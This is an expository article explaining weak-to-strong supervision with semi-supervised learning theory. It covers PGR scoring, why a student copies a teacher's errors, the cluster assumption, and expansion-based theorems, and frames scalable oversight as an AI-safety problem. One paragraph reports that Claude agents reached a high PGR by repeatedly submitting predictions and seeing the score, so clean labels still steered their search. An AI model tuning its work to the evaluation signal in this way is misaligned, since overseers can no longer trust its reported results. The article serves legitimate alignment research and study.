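# What semi-supervised learning theory predicts about weak-to-strong supervision

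## The setup: training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable machine-learning model, the *student*, on labels produced by a less capable model, the *teacher*. The student often ends up more accurate than the teacher, even though the teacher's labels are the only ones it trains on. This is called weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers in semi-supervised learning, the study of learning from few or unreliable labels plus a lot of unlabelled data, worked on closely related problems for decades before anyone posed this one for large language models. Their theories predict when the student will improve on the teacher and when it will copy the teacher's mistakes.

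Interest in the problem comes from AI safety. Developers steer current models largely by having people rate outputs and training the models to produce more of what people rate highly. This stops working when people can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones, and they become the weak teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, where no reviewer could confidently judge whether the code is safe to run or does what the user asked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, repeat a related warning that when AI systems do safety research themselves, flawed human judgement can let their errors through on questions that are hard to check.

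In 2023 nobody could run that experiment with people and a superhuman model, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman model. They had some reason to hope that the large model would do more than copy the small model's labels. A pretrained model that can write complicated code presumably also represents whether the code follows the instructions, so the labels would only need to bring out knowledge the model already has.

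### The experiment and its score

The procedure has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on clean labels, meaning correct ones. This is the teacher. Its predictions on examples it has not seen are the *weak labels*, some right and some wrong.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on clean labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task with good supervision.

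Burns and colleagues tested this setup with models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, which they converted to two-way classification, and also on chess puzzles and the data behind ChatGPT's reward model (a model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer). For the language tasks, they split each dataset in half, trained the teacher on one half and used it to label the other. They kept examples that shared a question or passage in the same half, because a teacher already trained on the answers would produce artificially accurate labels. The weak labels were probabilities for each class, so they preserved the teacher's uncertainty.

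The research group EleutherAI later repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. The experiment needs four separate sets of labels: clean labels to train the teacher, weak labels to train the student, more weak labels to decide when to stop training the student, and clean labels to score both models. The student never trained on clean labels, but it still beat the teacher on all 21 datasets where the teacher had left room for improvement.

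The usual score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student accuracy}-\text{teacher accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy}-\text{teacher accuracy}}$$

PGR is 0 if the student matches its teacher, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher.

PGR can mislead because it is a ratio. In a side experiment on photographs, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label images for two students built on stronger networks. The first student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The second was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 0.42. When the teacher's accuracy is close to the ceiling, the denominator is near zero and the score means very little, which is why EleutherAI dropped four datasets. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, treat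 beating the teacher and matching the clean-label student as separate benchmarks, neither of which implies the other. PGR puts both on one scale, so it helps to look at the three accuracies behind it.

The 2023 paper started this line of work, but later methods have beaten its results. Plain training on weak labels recovered between almost none and more than half of the gap, depending on the task and the models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, kept the setup and the score but used small open models. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents had no clean labels to train on, but they could submit predictions without limit and see the resulting PGR, so clean labels still guided their search. According to Anthropic's *Automated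 Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on production infrastructure brought no statistically significant gain. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses the teacher's internal states to predict which weak labels are correct and trains the student only on those. The resulting student matches and sometimes outperforms one trained on clean labels.

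The student can therefore score highly, at least on some testbeds, but a better method does not explain why it should improve on its teacher at all.

### Why copying looks like the default

Training pushes the student towards the weak labels. If the student learned to give the teacher's answer on every example, including new ones, it would have exactly the teacher's accuracy and a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues expect this outcome from plain training with unlimited data. Memorising the training examples would not necessarily have the same result, since PGR is measured on a separate test set. According to EleutherAI, whether the student outperforms the teacher depends on the student not being too good at its own training objective.

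The student can therefore outperform the teacher only if something keeps it from fitting the weak labels perfectly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the reasons that earlier theories assume: the student can represent the task better than the teacher, its training includes heavier or different regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated solutions), or training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. The student also has to depart from the weak labels mainly where they are wrong.

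Take a task with two classes. Let $e$ be the teacher's error rate. Let $g$ be the share of examples on which the student gives the teacher's answer, among those the teacher gets right, and $b$ the same share among those the teacher gets wrong. Where the teacher is right, the student is right exactly when it agrees, which contributes $(1-e)g$. Where the teacher is wrong, the only other answer is the correct one, so the student is right exactly when it disagrees, which contributes $e(1-b)$. Hence

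$$\text{student accuracy}=(1-e)\,g+e\,(1-b).$$

Subtracting the teacher's accuracy, $1-e$, leaves the gain:

$$\text{gain}=e\,(1-b)-(1-e)(1-g).$$

The first term measures the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects, and the second measures the teacher's correct answers that the student gets wrong. The student is more accurate than the teacher only if the first term is larger.

For a worked case, let the teacher be wrong on 30% of examples, and let the student agree with it on 95% of the examples it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. All examples then fall into four cells:

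| | Student agrees with the teacher | Student disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right (0.70) | 0.665, student right | 0.035, student wrong |
| Teacher wrong (0.30) | 0.180, student wrong | 0.120, student right |

The student's accuracy is 0.665 + 0.120 = 0.785, a gain of 0.085 over the teacher. With a ceiling of 0.9, the gap between teacher and ceiling is 0.2, so the PGR is 0.085 / 0.2 = 0.425. The student repeats most of the teacher's mistakes. If it kept the same share of the teacher's right answers, it would have to correct about 78% of the mistakes to reach the ceiling.

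A student doesn't improve on its teacher just by disagreeing with it. If the student disagrees at the same rate $d$ everywhere, the gain is $-d(1-2e)$, which is a loss whenever the teacher is more accurate than a coin flip. For example, overruling this teacher on a random tenth of examples lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.66. To gain, the student must disagree more than $(1-e)/e$ times as often where the teacher is wrong as where it is right. That ratio is about 2.3 for a teacher with 30% errors and 9 for one with 10% errors, so the student must be more selective when the teacher is better. This arithmetic assumes nothing about the models or the data, so a theory of weak-to-strong generalization has to explain why the student would disagree more often where the teacher is wrong.

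The overall *agreement*, the share of test examples on which student and teacher give the same answer, is $(1-e)g+eb$, or 0.845 in the worked case. Burns and colleagues found that with plain training, agreement is consistently high and often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. By the formula, agreement can exceed the teacher's accuracy only if the student copies more mistakes than it introduces on examples the teacher got right, so their students must have copied some errors. Agreement falls below the student's own accuracy exactly when $b$ is less than one half, that is, when the student corrects most of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw this in a handful of settings when they added a confidence loss, an extra training term that reinforces the student's own guesses.

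Raw agreement is a rough measure of copying, because accurate models often agree even when neither copies the other. Two unrelated classifiers that are each right on 90% of two-way questions will agree on 82% of them by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In the worked case, raw agreement is 0.845 and chance agreement is 0.614, so the corrected figure is (0.845 − 0.614)/(1 − 0.614), or about 0.6.

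With more than two possible answers, a student can reject a wrong label and still be wrong, so $e(1-b)$ becomes an upper limit on what it corrects. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) avoids this problem by counting the wrong labels for which the student answers correctly, $F$, and the correct labels for which it answers wrongly, $L$. Over $n$ examples, the student's accuracy minus the labels' accuracy is $(F-L)/n$, however many answers are possible. In one of the paper's comparisons, scored on whole answers, $F$ was zero in every run, so no student was more accurate than its labels.

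### What semi-supervised learning brings, and what is different here

Semi-supervised learning usually starts from a small set of examples with correct labels and a much larger set with none. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) surveys one approach, *self-training*, in which a classifier learns from the labelled set and then labels the unlabelled examples it is most confident about. A new classifier trains on the original set and the newly labelled examples, and the cycle repeats until there is nothing left to label. The literature calls the classifier's labels pseudolabels, which is another name for weak labels. *Co-training* uses two classifiers that see different information about each example, such as the text of a web page and the text of the links that point to it, and each trains on the other's labels.

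The copying puzzle already exists in this older setting. Amini and colleagues note that if self-training labels all the unlabelled examples at once, the new classifier performs exactly like the first. The standard remedy is to label only some of the examples in each round, usually those the classifier is most confident about.

In weak-to-strong training, the student is much more capable than the teacher, whereas in most earlier work the two are about equal or the student is smaller. The student is also pretrained, so it already has a good deal of relevant knowledge that did not come from the teacher, and it has no clean labels to learn from. Burns and colleagues point to two earlier studies in which the student was at least as capable as its teacher, but those students started from random weights and had correct labels available. A theorem about self-training therefore applies here only if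 its proof does not depend on clean labels or on the student resembling the teacher.

### Teacher errors are not random label noise

The teacher's errors may not behave like textbook label noise, which flips each label at random. Suppose there are two classes and each label is flipped with probability 0.3. The true class is still the more likely label for any given input, so a student that always predicts the more likely label is always right, even though it disagrees with about 30% of its training labels. Under this kind of noise, learning to predict the labels as well as possible also means learning the right answers, and more data helps with both.

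A teacher with an error rate of 0.3 is a fixed function of the input, so it returns the same wrong label each time it sees the same example. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) build their theory on this point in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For any one input, the chance of a wrong label is either 0 or 1, which rules out the common noise models. Burns and colleagues had described their teachers' errors as "instance-dependent" noise, meaning that the flip rate varies with the input, but Lang and colleagues doubt that even this description is suitable. A student that fit such a teacher perfectly would agree with it on every input, and so would also have an error rate of 0.3.

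Burns and colleagues tested the contrast on SciQ, a set of science questions. They gave the teacher only some of the features that a mid-sized language model extracts from each question and gave the student all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly. The student hardly improved on the teacher. They then replaced the teacher's labels with correct labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the teacher's accuracy, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

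However, the student does not always learn a fixed function. Lang and colleagues consider a teacher that is a simple rule. It labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves all others unlabelled. A student whose only input is which words occur can put all its weight on those two words, reproduce the rule perfectly and learn nothing more. A simple classifier on top of a pretrained sentence representation did better than the rule on the reviews the rule had labelled (*label correction*), and did reasonably well on the rest (*coverage expansion*). Both students had the same labels, with the same errors, but the rule's mistakes were harder to reproduce from the pretrained representation.

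Human teachers presumably make both random and systematic mistakes. A tired rater's slips are close to random, and enough labels will average them out. A misconception shared by all the raters is a function of the input, and a student that can represent it will only learn it more thoroughly from further labels.

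## The cluster assumption and pretrained representations

In semi-supervised learning, the *cluster assumption* is that examples in the same dense group tend to share a label. Pretraining may already have sorted the student's examples into groups that match the task's classes. The student then needs the weak labels only to determine which class each group belongs to, and a teacher that is often wrong can still label most groups correctly.

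Each example can be represented as a point, with similar examples close together. In Seeger's early wording of the cluster assumption, two points should have the same label if some path between them stays in densely populated regions. Under a closely related idea, low-density separation, the boundary between classes should run through sparsely populated regions, because a boundary through a dense region would split a cluster in two.

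Rigollet (2007) made this precise in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*. Let $p(x)$ be the density of examples at the point $x$, and choose a threshold $\lambda$. The clusters are the connected pieces of the dense region, where $p(x)\ge\lambda$. The assumption is that the more likely label is the same everywhere in a cluster, although individual examples may have the other label. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the assumption stronger, since the dense region grows and separate clusters can merge. The assumption doesn't apply to examples outside the dense region.

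### How many labels it takes to name the groups

Castelli and Cover (1995, 1996) studied a very favourable case in which the learner has enough unlabelled data to identify the exact distribution of examples in each of two classes, but not which distribution belongs to which class. As Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008) explain in *Unlabeled data*, the learner then only has to choose between two hypotheses, and its error approaches the best achievable error exponentially fast as the number of labels grows.

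A single labelled example can greatly reduce the expected error. Let $r$ be the error rate of the best possible classifier. The learner already has that classifier's decision boundary and lacks only the class on each side, so it assigns the classes to match the one label. This assignment is correct with probability $1-r$, giving an error rate of $r$, and swapped with probability $r$, giving an error rate of $1-r$. The expected error rate is therefore $2r(1-r)$, or 0.18 when $r$ is 0.1. Each further label adds evidence about which of the two assignments is correct.

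Rigollet's learner has to find the clusters itself, and there can be more than two. It estimates the dense region from the unlabelled examples, splits it into connected pieces (merging any that nearly touch), and gives each piece the majority label among the labelled examples inside it. If the density is known exactly, then with $n$ labelled examples

$$\text{excess error on the clusters}\;\le\;2\sum_j \delta_j\,e^{-n\delta_j^2/2}.$$

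Excess error means error beyond that of the best possible classifier. The quantity $\delta_j$ is the share of examples in cluster $j$, multiplied by the average gap there between the probabilities of the two labels. A cluster with a tenth of the data and a 70/30 split of labels has $\delta_j=0.1\times0.4=0.04$. When the learner has to estimate the clusters from $m$ unlabelled examples, the bound gains a term that shrinks as a power of $m$.

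The proof treats each label as a vote of +1 or −1 and applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. The votes are reliable only if $\delta_j$ is not too small, and halving it quadruples the number of labels needed for the same exponent. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of such theorems, notes that the guarantee therefore does not hold uniformly over all distributions, though one would normally want it to. Rigollet shows that, outside the clusters, unlabelled data do not improve the rate at which error falls.

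### When unlabelled data do not help

Unlabelled data cannot show whether the cluster assumption is true, because the labels could be unrelated to the clusters. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, studied a learner that is given the exact distribution of the unlabelled examples, with no assumptions about the labels. For basic classifiers on a line and a smooth distribution, they showed that knowing the distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They conjectured that something similar holds in general.

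Ben-David and colleagues also showed that low-density separation can put the boundary in the wrong place even when each class forms a single bump. In one example, the first class follows a bell curve centred at 0 and the second a wider one centred at 4. They put the error at about 0.21 for a boundary at the sparsest point between the two centres, against 0.17 for the best boundary. If instead the curves are equally wide and their centres are two standard deviations apart, they merge into one bump, and the best boundary is at its densest point.

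Even if Rigollet's assumption holds, they argue, knowing the distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of $d$, the number of dimensions. A learner without unlabelled data can divide the space into $k$ cells, one per cluster, using a number of labels that grows roughly as $kd$, compared with $k$ for a learner that knows the distribution. This limit allows only a small reduction for data in two or three dimensions, but it allows a large one for the internal representation of a large language model, which has thousands.

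Singh and colleagues asked when the saving actually appears. Suppose the data fill a box with sides of length 1 and a gap of width $\gamma$ separates the clusters. The typical distance between neighbouring points is about $n^{-1/d}$ for the $n$ labelled examples and $m^{-1/d}$ for the $m$ unlabelled ones. If the gap is wider than the first distance, the labelled examples alone reveal the clusters. If it is narrower than the second, even the unlabelled examples can't. Unlabelled data help when the gap lies in between. (Clusters that overlap can also be found, from the jump in density where they do.)

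With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, and without the theorem's constants and logarithms, the distances in two dimensions are 0.1 and 0.01, so a gap of 0.05 is visible only in the unlabelled data. In ten dimensions they are 0.63 and 0.40, and both samples are so sparse that a hundred times as much data makes little difference. Raw text and images have far more dimensions, so the clusters have to appear in a better representation of the data.

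Pretraining could supply that description. *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?* observes that existing theory focuses on cases where unlabelled data alone are enough to learn a good boundary. That condition is severely restrictive for a model that starts from scratch, but people hope it roughly holds for a large pretrained model.

### What the assumption predicts for a student

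Two examples are close for a student if its network computes similar representations (lists of numbers) for them. Suppose pretraining has grouped the examples so that each group contains a single class, and the student gives one answer per group. Training on weak labels then amounts to a majority vote in each group, which is correct as long as the teacher is right more often than wrong within that group. The voting argument doesn't require clean labels or a student that resembles its teacher, so it also applies to weak-to-strong supervision.

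Let a group contain $k$ labelled examples, and let the teacher get each one wrong independently with probability $e<1/2$. By Hoeffding's inequality,

$$P(\text{wrong majority})\;\le\;e^{-2k(1/2-e)^2},$$

where the first $e$ on the right is the base of the natural logarithm. For 101 examples and a teacher that is wrong 30% of the time, the exponent is $-2\times101\times0.04=-8.08$ and the bound is about 0.0003. The exact probability is smaller still, about 0.00001. With ten such groups, the chance of misnaming even one is below 0.4%. The student is then almost certainly right on everything, although it trained on labels that were 70% correct.

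This works even when the teacher's errors aren't random. If the teacher is always wrong on the same 30% of a group and the training examples are a random sample from that group, the sampled labels behave like independent votes. Whether it works depends on how the errors are spread over the groups.

Now suppose the same teacher is wrong on every example in three of ten equal groups and right on all the others. The vote in each of those three groups is unanimous and wrong, so the student keeps all of the teacher's errors and its accuracy stays at 0.70. More labels from the teacher don't change this. The teacher's error rate is the same in both cases, so its accuracy alone doesn't determine the student's accuracy.

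Errors can also be partly concentrated, and then voting can even do harm. With enough labels per group, the results for ten equal groups are:

| How a teacher's 30% errors are spread | Student accuracy | Gain over teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 30% wrong in every group | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| 60% wrong in two groups, 22.5% in eight | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 100% wrong in three groups, 0% in seven | 0.70 | 0 |
| 55% wrong in five groups, 5% in five | 0.50 | −0.20 |

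In the last row, the teacher is wrong on 55% of examples in half of the groups, and the vote makes the student wrong on every example in those groups. The student's accuracy is the share of examples in groups where the teacher is right more than half the time. *Expansion* is a graded version of the same idea that replaces sharply bounded groups with overlapping neighbourhoods.

Groups that mix classes lower the ceiling but don't by themselves lower the PGR. If each group is 90% one class, a student that gives one answer per group can't exceed 90% accuracy, even with clean labels, and the ceiling model has the same limit. If the teacher's errors are scattered, the student still reaches that ceiling and the PGR is 1. So under this theory, a PGR well below 1 points to concentrated errors, too few labels per group, or a student that doesn't take a majority vote within each group.

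### Experiments on representations

The image experiment by Burns and colleagues is a good test of this because the two student networks were pretrained with DINO, a method that uses no labels. Burns and colleagues froze the networks and trained only a linear probe (a single linear classifier on top of the representation) on 40,000 photographs labeled by AlexNet, keeping another 10,000 for scoring. The students were about 4 and 8 points more accurate than AlexNet. Training the probe could not change the representations, so the students' advantage must have come from how pretraining had arranged the images.

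Simple voting explains the size of the gain less well. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each class has about 40 training images, and AlexNet labels more than half of them correctly on average. If its errors were scattered over many wrong classes, the correct label should win nearly every vote, and both students should come close to their ceilings. But the student on the weaker network fell 3 points short, and the one on the stronger network almost 11. AlexNet presumably confuses similar classes repeatedly, which would concentrate its errors, but Burns and colleagues did not break down the errors by group. They also trained the two probes for different lengths of time, which may partly explain the better network's lower PGR.

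A second experiment added unlabelled data from the task itself. Plain weak-to-strong training recovered only about 10% of the gap on ChatGPT's reward-modelling data. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of all the answers, including those rated worst, without showing it which ones people preferred, and then trained it on the weak labels. This *generative finetuning* raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even against a ceiling model given the same extra training. PGR also improved when both teacher and student were finetuned this way.

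This is close to the classic semi-supervised comparison, with more unlabelled data and the same kind of labels. The cluster assumption predicts the result, but so would almost any theory in which representations matter. The answers could also come from people or from stronger models, so the text may have leaked some information about what a good answer looks like.

Burns and colleagues also used linear probes to ask whether the classes were already easy to separate in a language model. They averaged the results over a subset of their language tasks:

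| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the pretrained model, clean labels | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with clean labels | 78% |
| Full finetuning on clean labels | 82% |

The 10-point difference between the first and last rows suggests that pretraining had not fully separated the classes, at least not linearly in the final layer. Finetuning on weak labels closed 60% of that difference. So besides naming groups that already existed, the weak labels changed the representation in a way that made the *correct* classes easier to separate, even though some of the labels were wrong. The 78% is not a weak-to-strong result, because the final probe needed clean labels.

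A gain doesn't seem to require the change in representation, though. When Burns and colleagues froze both models and trained linear probes on weak labels, they saw much the same pattern as with full finetuning, at lower accuracy. They also tried to protect the pretrained representation by training a probe first and then the whole network, but this did no better than ordinary finetuning. That is mild evidence against the view that finetuning damages a good grouping, but they did not tune the method carefully.

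Linear probes are an indirect way to look for clusters. A flat boundary can separate the classes even if it cuts through a dense cloud of points. Conversely, four tight clusters at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class, satisfy the cluster assumption, but no straight line separates the two classes.

### Better representations without clusters

Later work ties weak-to-strong gains more closely to pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to outperform their teachers. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on, and it correlated with how far the model represented concepts as directions in its internal activity.

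Their theory explains this without assuming clusters. The inputs follow a single bell-shaped distribution, stretched along one direction, and the correct answer depends on a direction that pretraining may or may not have found. A student that starts from random weights on a hard enough task learns essentially nothing, even from clean labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. If pretraining places the student close enough to the correct direction, training on weak labels moves it closer until the teacher's bias stops further progress. For three example functions, the theory guarantees this improvement only from starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the function, though in simulations the range extended to about 50 degrees.

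A single bell-shaped cloud has no sparse gap, so its dense region is one connected piece at every threshold. Under Rigollet's assumption, every example in that region would have the same label. The student in this theory can outperform its teacher even where the cluster assumption fails. The checkpoint results are therefore good evidence that pretraining matters, but they do not favour an explanation based on clusters over one based on directions.

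*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a description that covers both. It characterizes each model by which labellings of the data the main patterns in its representation can express. The teacher's mistakes come mostly from what its patterns can't express, and the student learns only the part of these mistakes that its own patterns can express. Let $P_w$ and $P_s$ keep the part of a labelling that the teacher and the student can express, respectively, and let $I$ leave a labelling unchanged. The mistakes that reach the student then depend on $P_s(I-P_w)$.

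Majority voting is a special case of this. If the student's patterns only record which group an example belongs to, $P_s$ replaces each value in a labelling with its group's average. Scattered errors weaken that average but don't change the majority label, while errors that fill a whole group pass through unchanged, as in the three bad groups above. A richer representation can express finer patterns, including some of the teacher's systematic errors, so a more capable student doesn't necessarily copy fewer errors.

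### Voting among nearest neighbours

EleutherAI came closest to testing a vote among neighboring examples. For each test example, they found the 50 training examples with the nearest activations in the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and predicted from those examples' weak labels. If nearby examples shared a class and the teacher's errors were scattered at random, this should have worked very well, because the majority of 50 labels is almost never wrong when 30% of the teacher's labels are wrong.

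The neighbour vote did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training on many datasets, though it occasionally did better. Consulting more neighbours made the predictions steadily worse on most datasets, whereas the vote would become more reliable in a large group of examples with the same true label and scattered errors. Using the neighbours to remove the most suspicious tenth of the weak labels, or to relabel the training data, did not beat ordinary training.

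One possible reason is that the nearest examples are similar in subject rather than in correctness. Many of these tasks show a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct. A right and a wrong answer to the same question share their subject and most of their words, so they may well be neighbours despite having opposite labels. A finetuned student can learn to ignore the subject and focus on correctness, but a vote based on overall distance can't. The result is therefore evidence against clusters in this model's raw representation, but weaker evidence against clusters along the few directions that matter for the task.

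None of these experiments measured clusters directly. Doing so would require grouping the examples in the student's representation without using labels, then using clean labels to check how pure each group is and how often the teacher is wrong in it. The cluster assumption predicts that the student will correct the teacher's errors in groups where the teacher is mostly right, and lose the teacher's correct answers in groups where it is mostly wrong. Overall accuracy or PGR can't show this, because gains in some groups can hide losses in others.

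## Expansion: when neighbouring examples correct wrong labels

Majority voting works only if the examples fall into separate groups. The expansion argument makes a weaker assumption, that enough of the wrongly labelled examples are similar to correctly labelled ones. If the student tends to answer similar examples alike, it can't learn the teacher's mistakes without also getting many of the correctly labelled examples wrong. Training on the weak labels discourages those extra errors, because most of the labels are correct.

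### Self-training with consistent neighbours

In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) use this idea to prove a guarantee for self-training. They start with changes to an input that should not change its label, such as a tiny shift in its numerical values or a standard data augmentation like cropping an image. Two examples are *neighbours* if allowed changes to each can produce the same result. The *neighbourhood* of a set $V$, written $N(V)$, contains every example that neighbours some member of $V$.

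Let $P_i(V)$ be the share of class $i$ that lies in $V$. The class *expands* by a factor $t$ if

$$P_i(N(V))\;\ge\;\min\{t\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

for every set $V$ up to some chosen size. With $t=5$, the neighbourhood of any 4% of the class covers at least 20% of it. Wei and colleagues also assume that the classes are well separated, meaning that an allowed change can alter the true class for only a small share $\mu$ of examples.

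The student then trains on two goals at once. Let $D$ be the share of examples on which it disagrees with the teacher, and $R$ the share on which some allowed change would alter its answer. Training minimises

$$\frac{t+1}{t-1}\,D+\frac{2t}{t-1}\,R.$$

Let $e$ be the teacher's overall error rate. The theorem requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of every class, and sets up to the size of its worst per-class error to expand by a factor above 3. Then

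$$\text{student error}\;\le\;\frac{2}{t-1}\,e+\frac{2t}{t-1}\,\mu.$$

Here $t$ is the smaller of the expansion factor and one divided by the worst per-class error rate. If the teacher mislabels 20% of every class, $t = 5$, and $\mu = 0$, then the student's error is at most 10%, half the teacher's.

The proof works by counting disagreements between the student and the teacher. In this example, the student always answers neighbours alike and disagrees with the teacher on 20% of examples. If both were wrong on the same 6% of examples, the neighbourhood of that 6% would cover at least 30% of the data. The teacher mislabels only 20%, so at least 10% of the data would be neighbours with correct labels. The student would give these neighbours the same wrong answers, and so disagree with the teacher on all of them. It would also disagree on the 14% of examples where only the teacher is wrong. The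 total would be at least 24%, which contradicts the assumed 20%. The same count shows that the shared mistakes can't exceed $e/(t-1)$, which is 5% here. The student's mistakes on correctly labelled examples can't exceed the shared mistakes, so its total error is at most 10%.

The consistency term makes copying the teacher a worse solution than classifying perfectly. A perfect classifier in this example has $D=0.2$ and $R=0$, so its objective is 0.3. A copy of the teacher has $D=0$, but the lemma behind the theorem implies that its $R$ is at least 0.16, so its objective is at least 0.4.

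Expansion has to hold across all possible examples. Wei and colleagues don't expect it to hold within a training set, where examples are usually too far apart to be neighbours. They illustrate this with classes that follow bell curves in many dimensions. Two examples of one class can be much further apart than the centres of two different classes, so grouping the training examples by distance fails, yet each class still expands. They also took images that a classifier got wrong and searched everything an image generator could produce for similar images that the classifier got right. The images they found were much closer to the misclassified ones than the nearest in a sample of 100,000 generated images. EleutherAI's vote among the 50 nearest training examples is therefore a poor test of expansion, because it used only the training set.

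The theorem treats the teacher as a fixed function and doesn't require the student to resemble it or see any clean labels, so in principle it applies to weak-to-strong supervision. However, it also assumes a consistency term in the training objective, which ordinary weak-to-strong training lacks, and the weights in that objective depend on an expansion factor that nobody knows.

### A theorem for weak teachers

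Lang and colleagues proved a version that applies to any sufficiently consistent student, however it was trained. It treats each true class separately and covers the examples the teacher labelled, while a companion theorem covers those the teacher left unlabelled. Any symmetric definition of a neighbour works, such as paraphrases of a text or examples within some distance in a representation.

Their expansion constant $c$ compares the correctly labelled and wrongly labelled parts of a class. Take a set of correctly labelled examples that the student gets right and whose neighbours all get the same answer from the student. If this set makes up a share $u$ of the correctly labelled part, its neighbours must make up more than a share $cu$ of the wrongly labelled part. The constant can't exceed 1, because the neighbours of the whole correctly labelled part can make up at most all of the wrongly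 labelled part. So $c$ is on a different scale from $t$, which had to exceed 3. The requirement applies only to sets that exceed a minimum share $q$ and that some available student would produce.

Let $e$ now be the teacher's error rate within the class and $D$ the share of its weak labels there that the student does not reproduce. A student is *robust* at an example if it gives every neighbour the same answer. The theorem states that

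$$\text{student error}\;\le\;\frac{2e}{1-2e}\,P(\text{student not robust})+D+e\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right),$$

under these conditions:

- The teacher is wrong on less than half of the class.
- The minimum share $q$ is below $\tfrac34(1-2e)$.
- The share of examples on which the student either disagrees with the weak label or is not robust is at most $(1-e+3ce)/4$.

Without expansion, the bound on a fully robust student's error would be $D+e$. This is trivially true, since the student can be wrong only where it disagrees with the teacher or where the teacher is wrong. The sum counts every corrected label twice, once as a disagreement and once as a teacher mistake, even though the student labels that example correctly. If the student corrects a share $h$ of the wrong labels, its error is therefore at most $D+e-2eh$.

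Expansion gives a lower bound on $h$. Suppose a fully robust student is right on a share $g$ of the correctly labelled examples. The neighbours of the examples it gets right include at least a share $cg$ of the wrongly labelled examples. Because the student is robust, it gives those neighbours the same, correct answer, so $h\ge cg$. The third condition ensures that $g$ is at least three quarters. Substituting $\tfrac34c$ for $h$ gives $D+e-2e\cdot\tfrac34c$, which produces the factor $\tfrac32$.

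The remaining term is the penalty for inconsistent answers. Its multiplier is 0.25 when the teacher's error rate is 10%, 0.67 at 20% and 1.5 at 30%, so a student needs to be more consistent when its teacher is worse.

For a worked case, let the student be fully robust, with $e=0.2$ and $D=0.2$. If $c=0.8$, the bound is

$$0.2+0.2\,(1-1.2)=0.16,$$

which is below the teacher's error rate, so the student must correct some labels on balance. If $c=0.5$, the bound is $0.2+0.2\,(1-0.75)=0.25$ and guarantees no improvement. The two cases meet at $c=2/3$. A tighter version in the same paper gives 0.10 and 0.23. At $c=0.8$, the worst student it allows is right on about 94% of the rightly labelled examples and corrects 75% of the wrong labels.

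A bound of 0.25 is an upper limit on the student's error, so the student can still do better than its teacher, even without a guarantee.

The groups in the previous section are extreme cases. If all examples in a class neighbour one another, $c$ is 1. If the class contains a separate group that the teacher mislabels completely, no example in that group has a correctly labelled neighbour. If the teacher makes no other mistakes in the class, $c$ is 0, the bound falls back to $D+e$, and majority voting also fails.

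*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the theorem to argue for reducing the teacher's error rate before training. When $c$ is above 2/3, the last term is negative, so lowering $e$ alone makes the bound worse. The argument then works only if $D$ also falls, which is plausible because a robust student has fewer wrong labels to reject.

### Why copying the teacher does not refute the theorem

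The bound doesn't apply to an exact copy of the teacher, because the copy fails the third condition. The copy has $D=0$, and with $e=0.2$ and $c=0.8$, the last two terms of the bound add up to −0.04, while the copy's real error is 0.2.

The copy is right on every correctly labelled example and wrong on every wrongly labelled one, so it gives different answers wherever the two are neighbours. The second condition puts $q$ below 0.45 here, so if 45% of the correctly labelled examples had no wrongly labelled neighbour, they would form a large set that fails to expand. More than 55% of them must therefore have a wrongly labelled neighbour, which is more than 44% of the whole class. The copy is not robust at any of these examples, and the third condition allows at most 32%.

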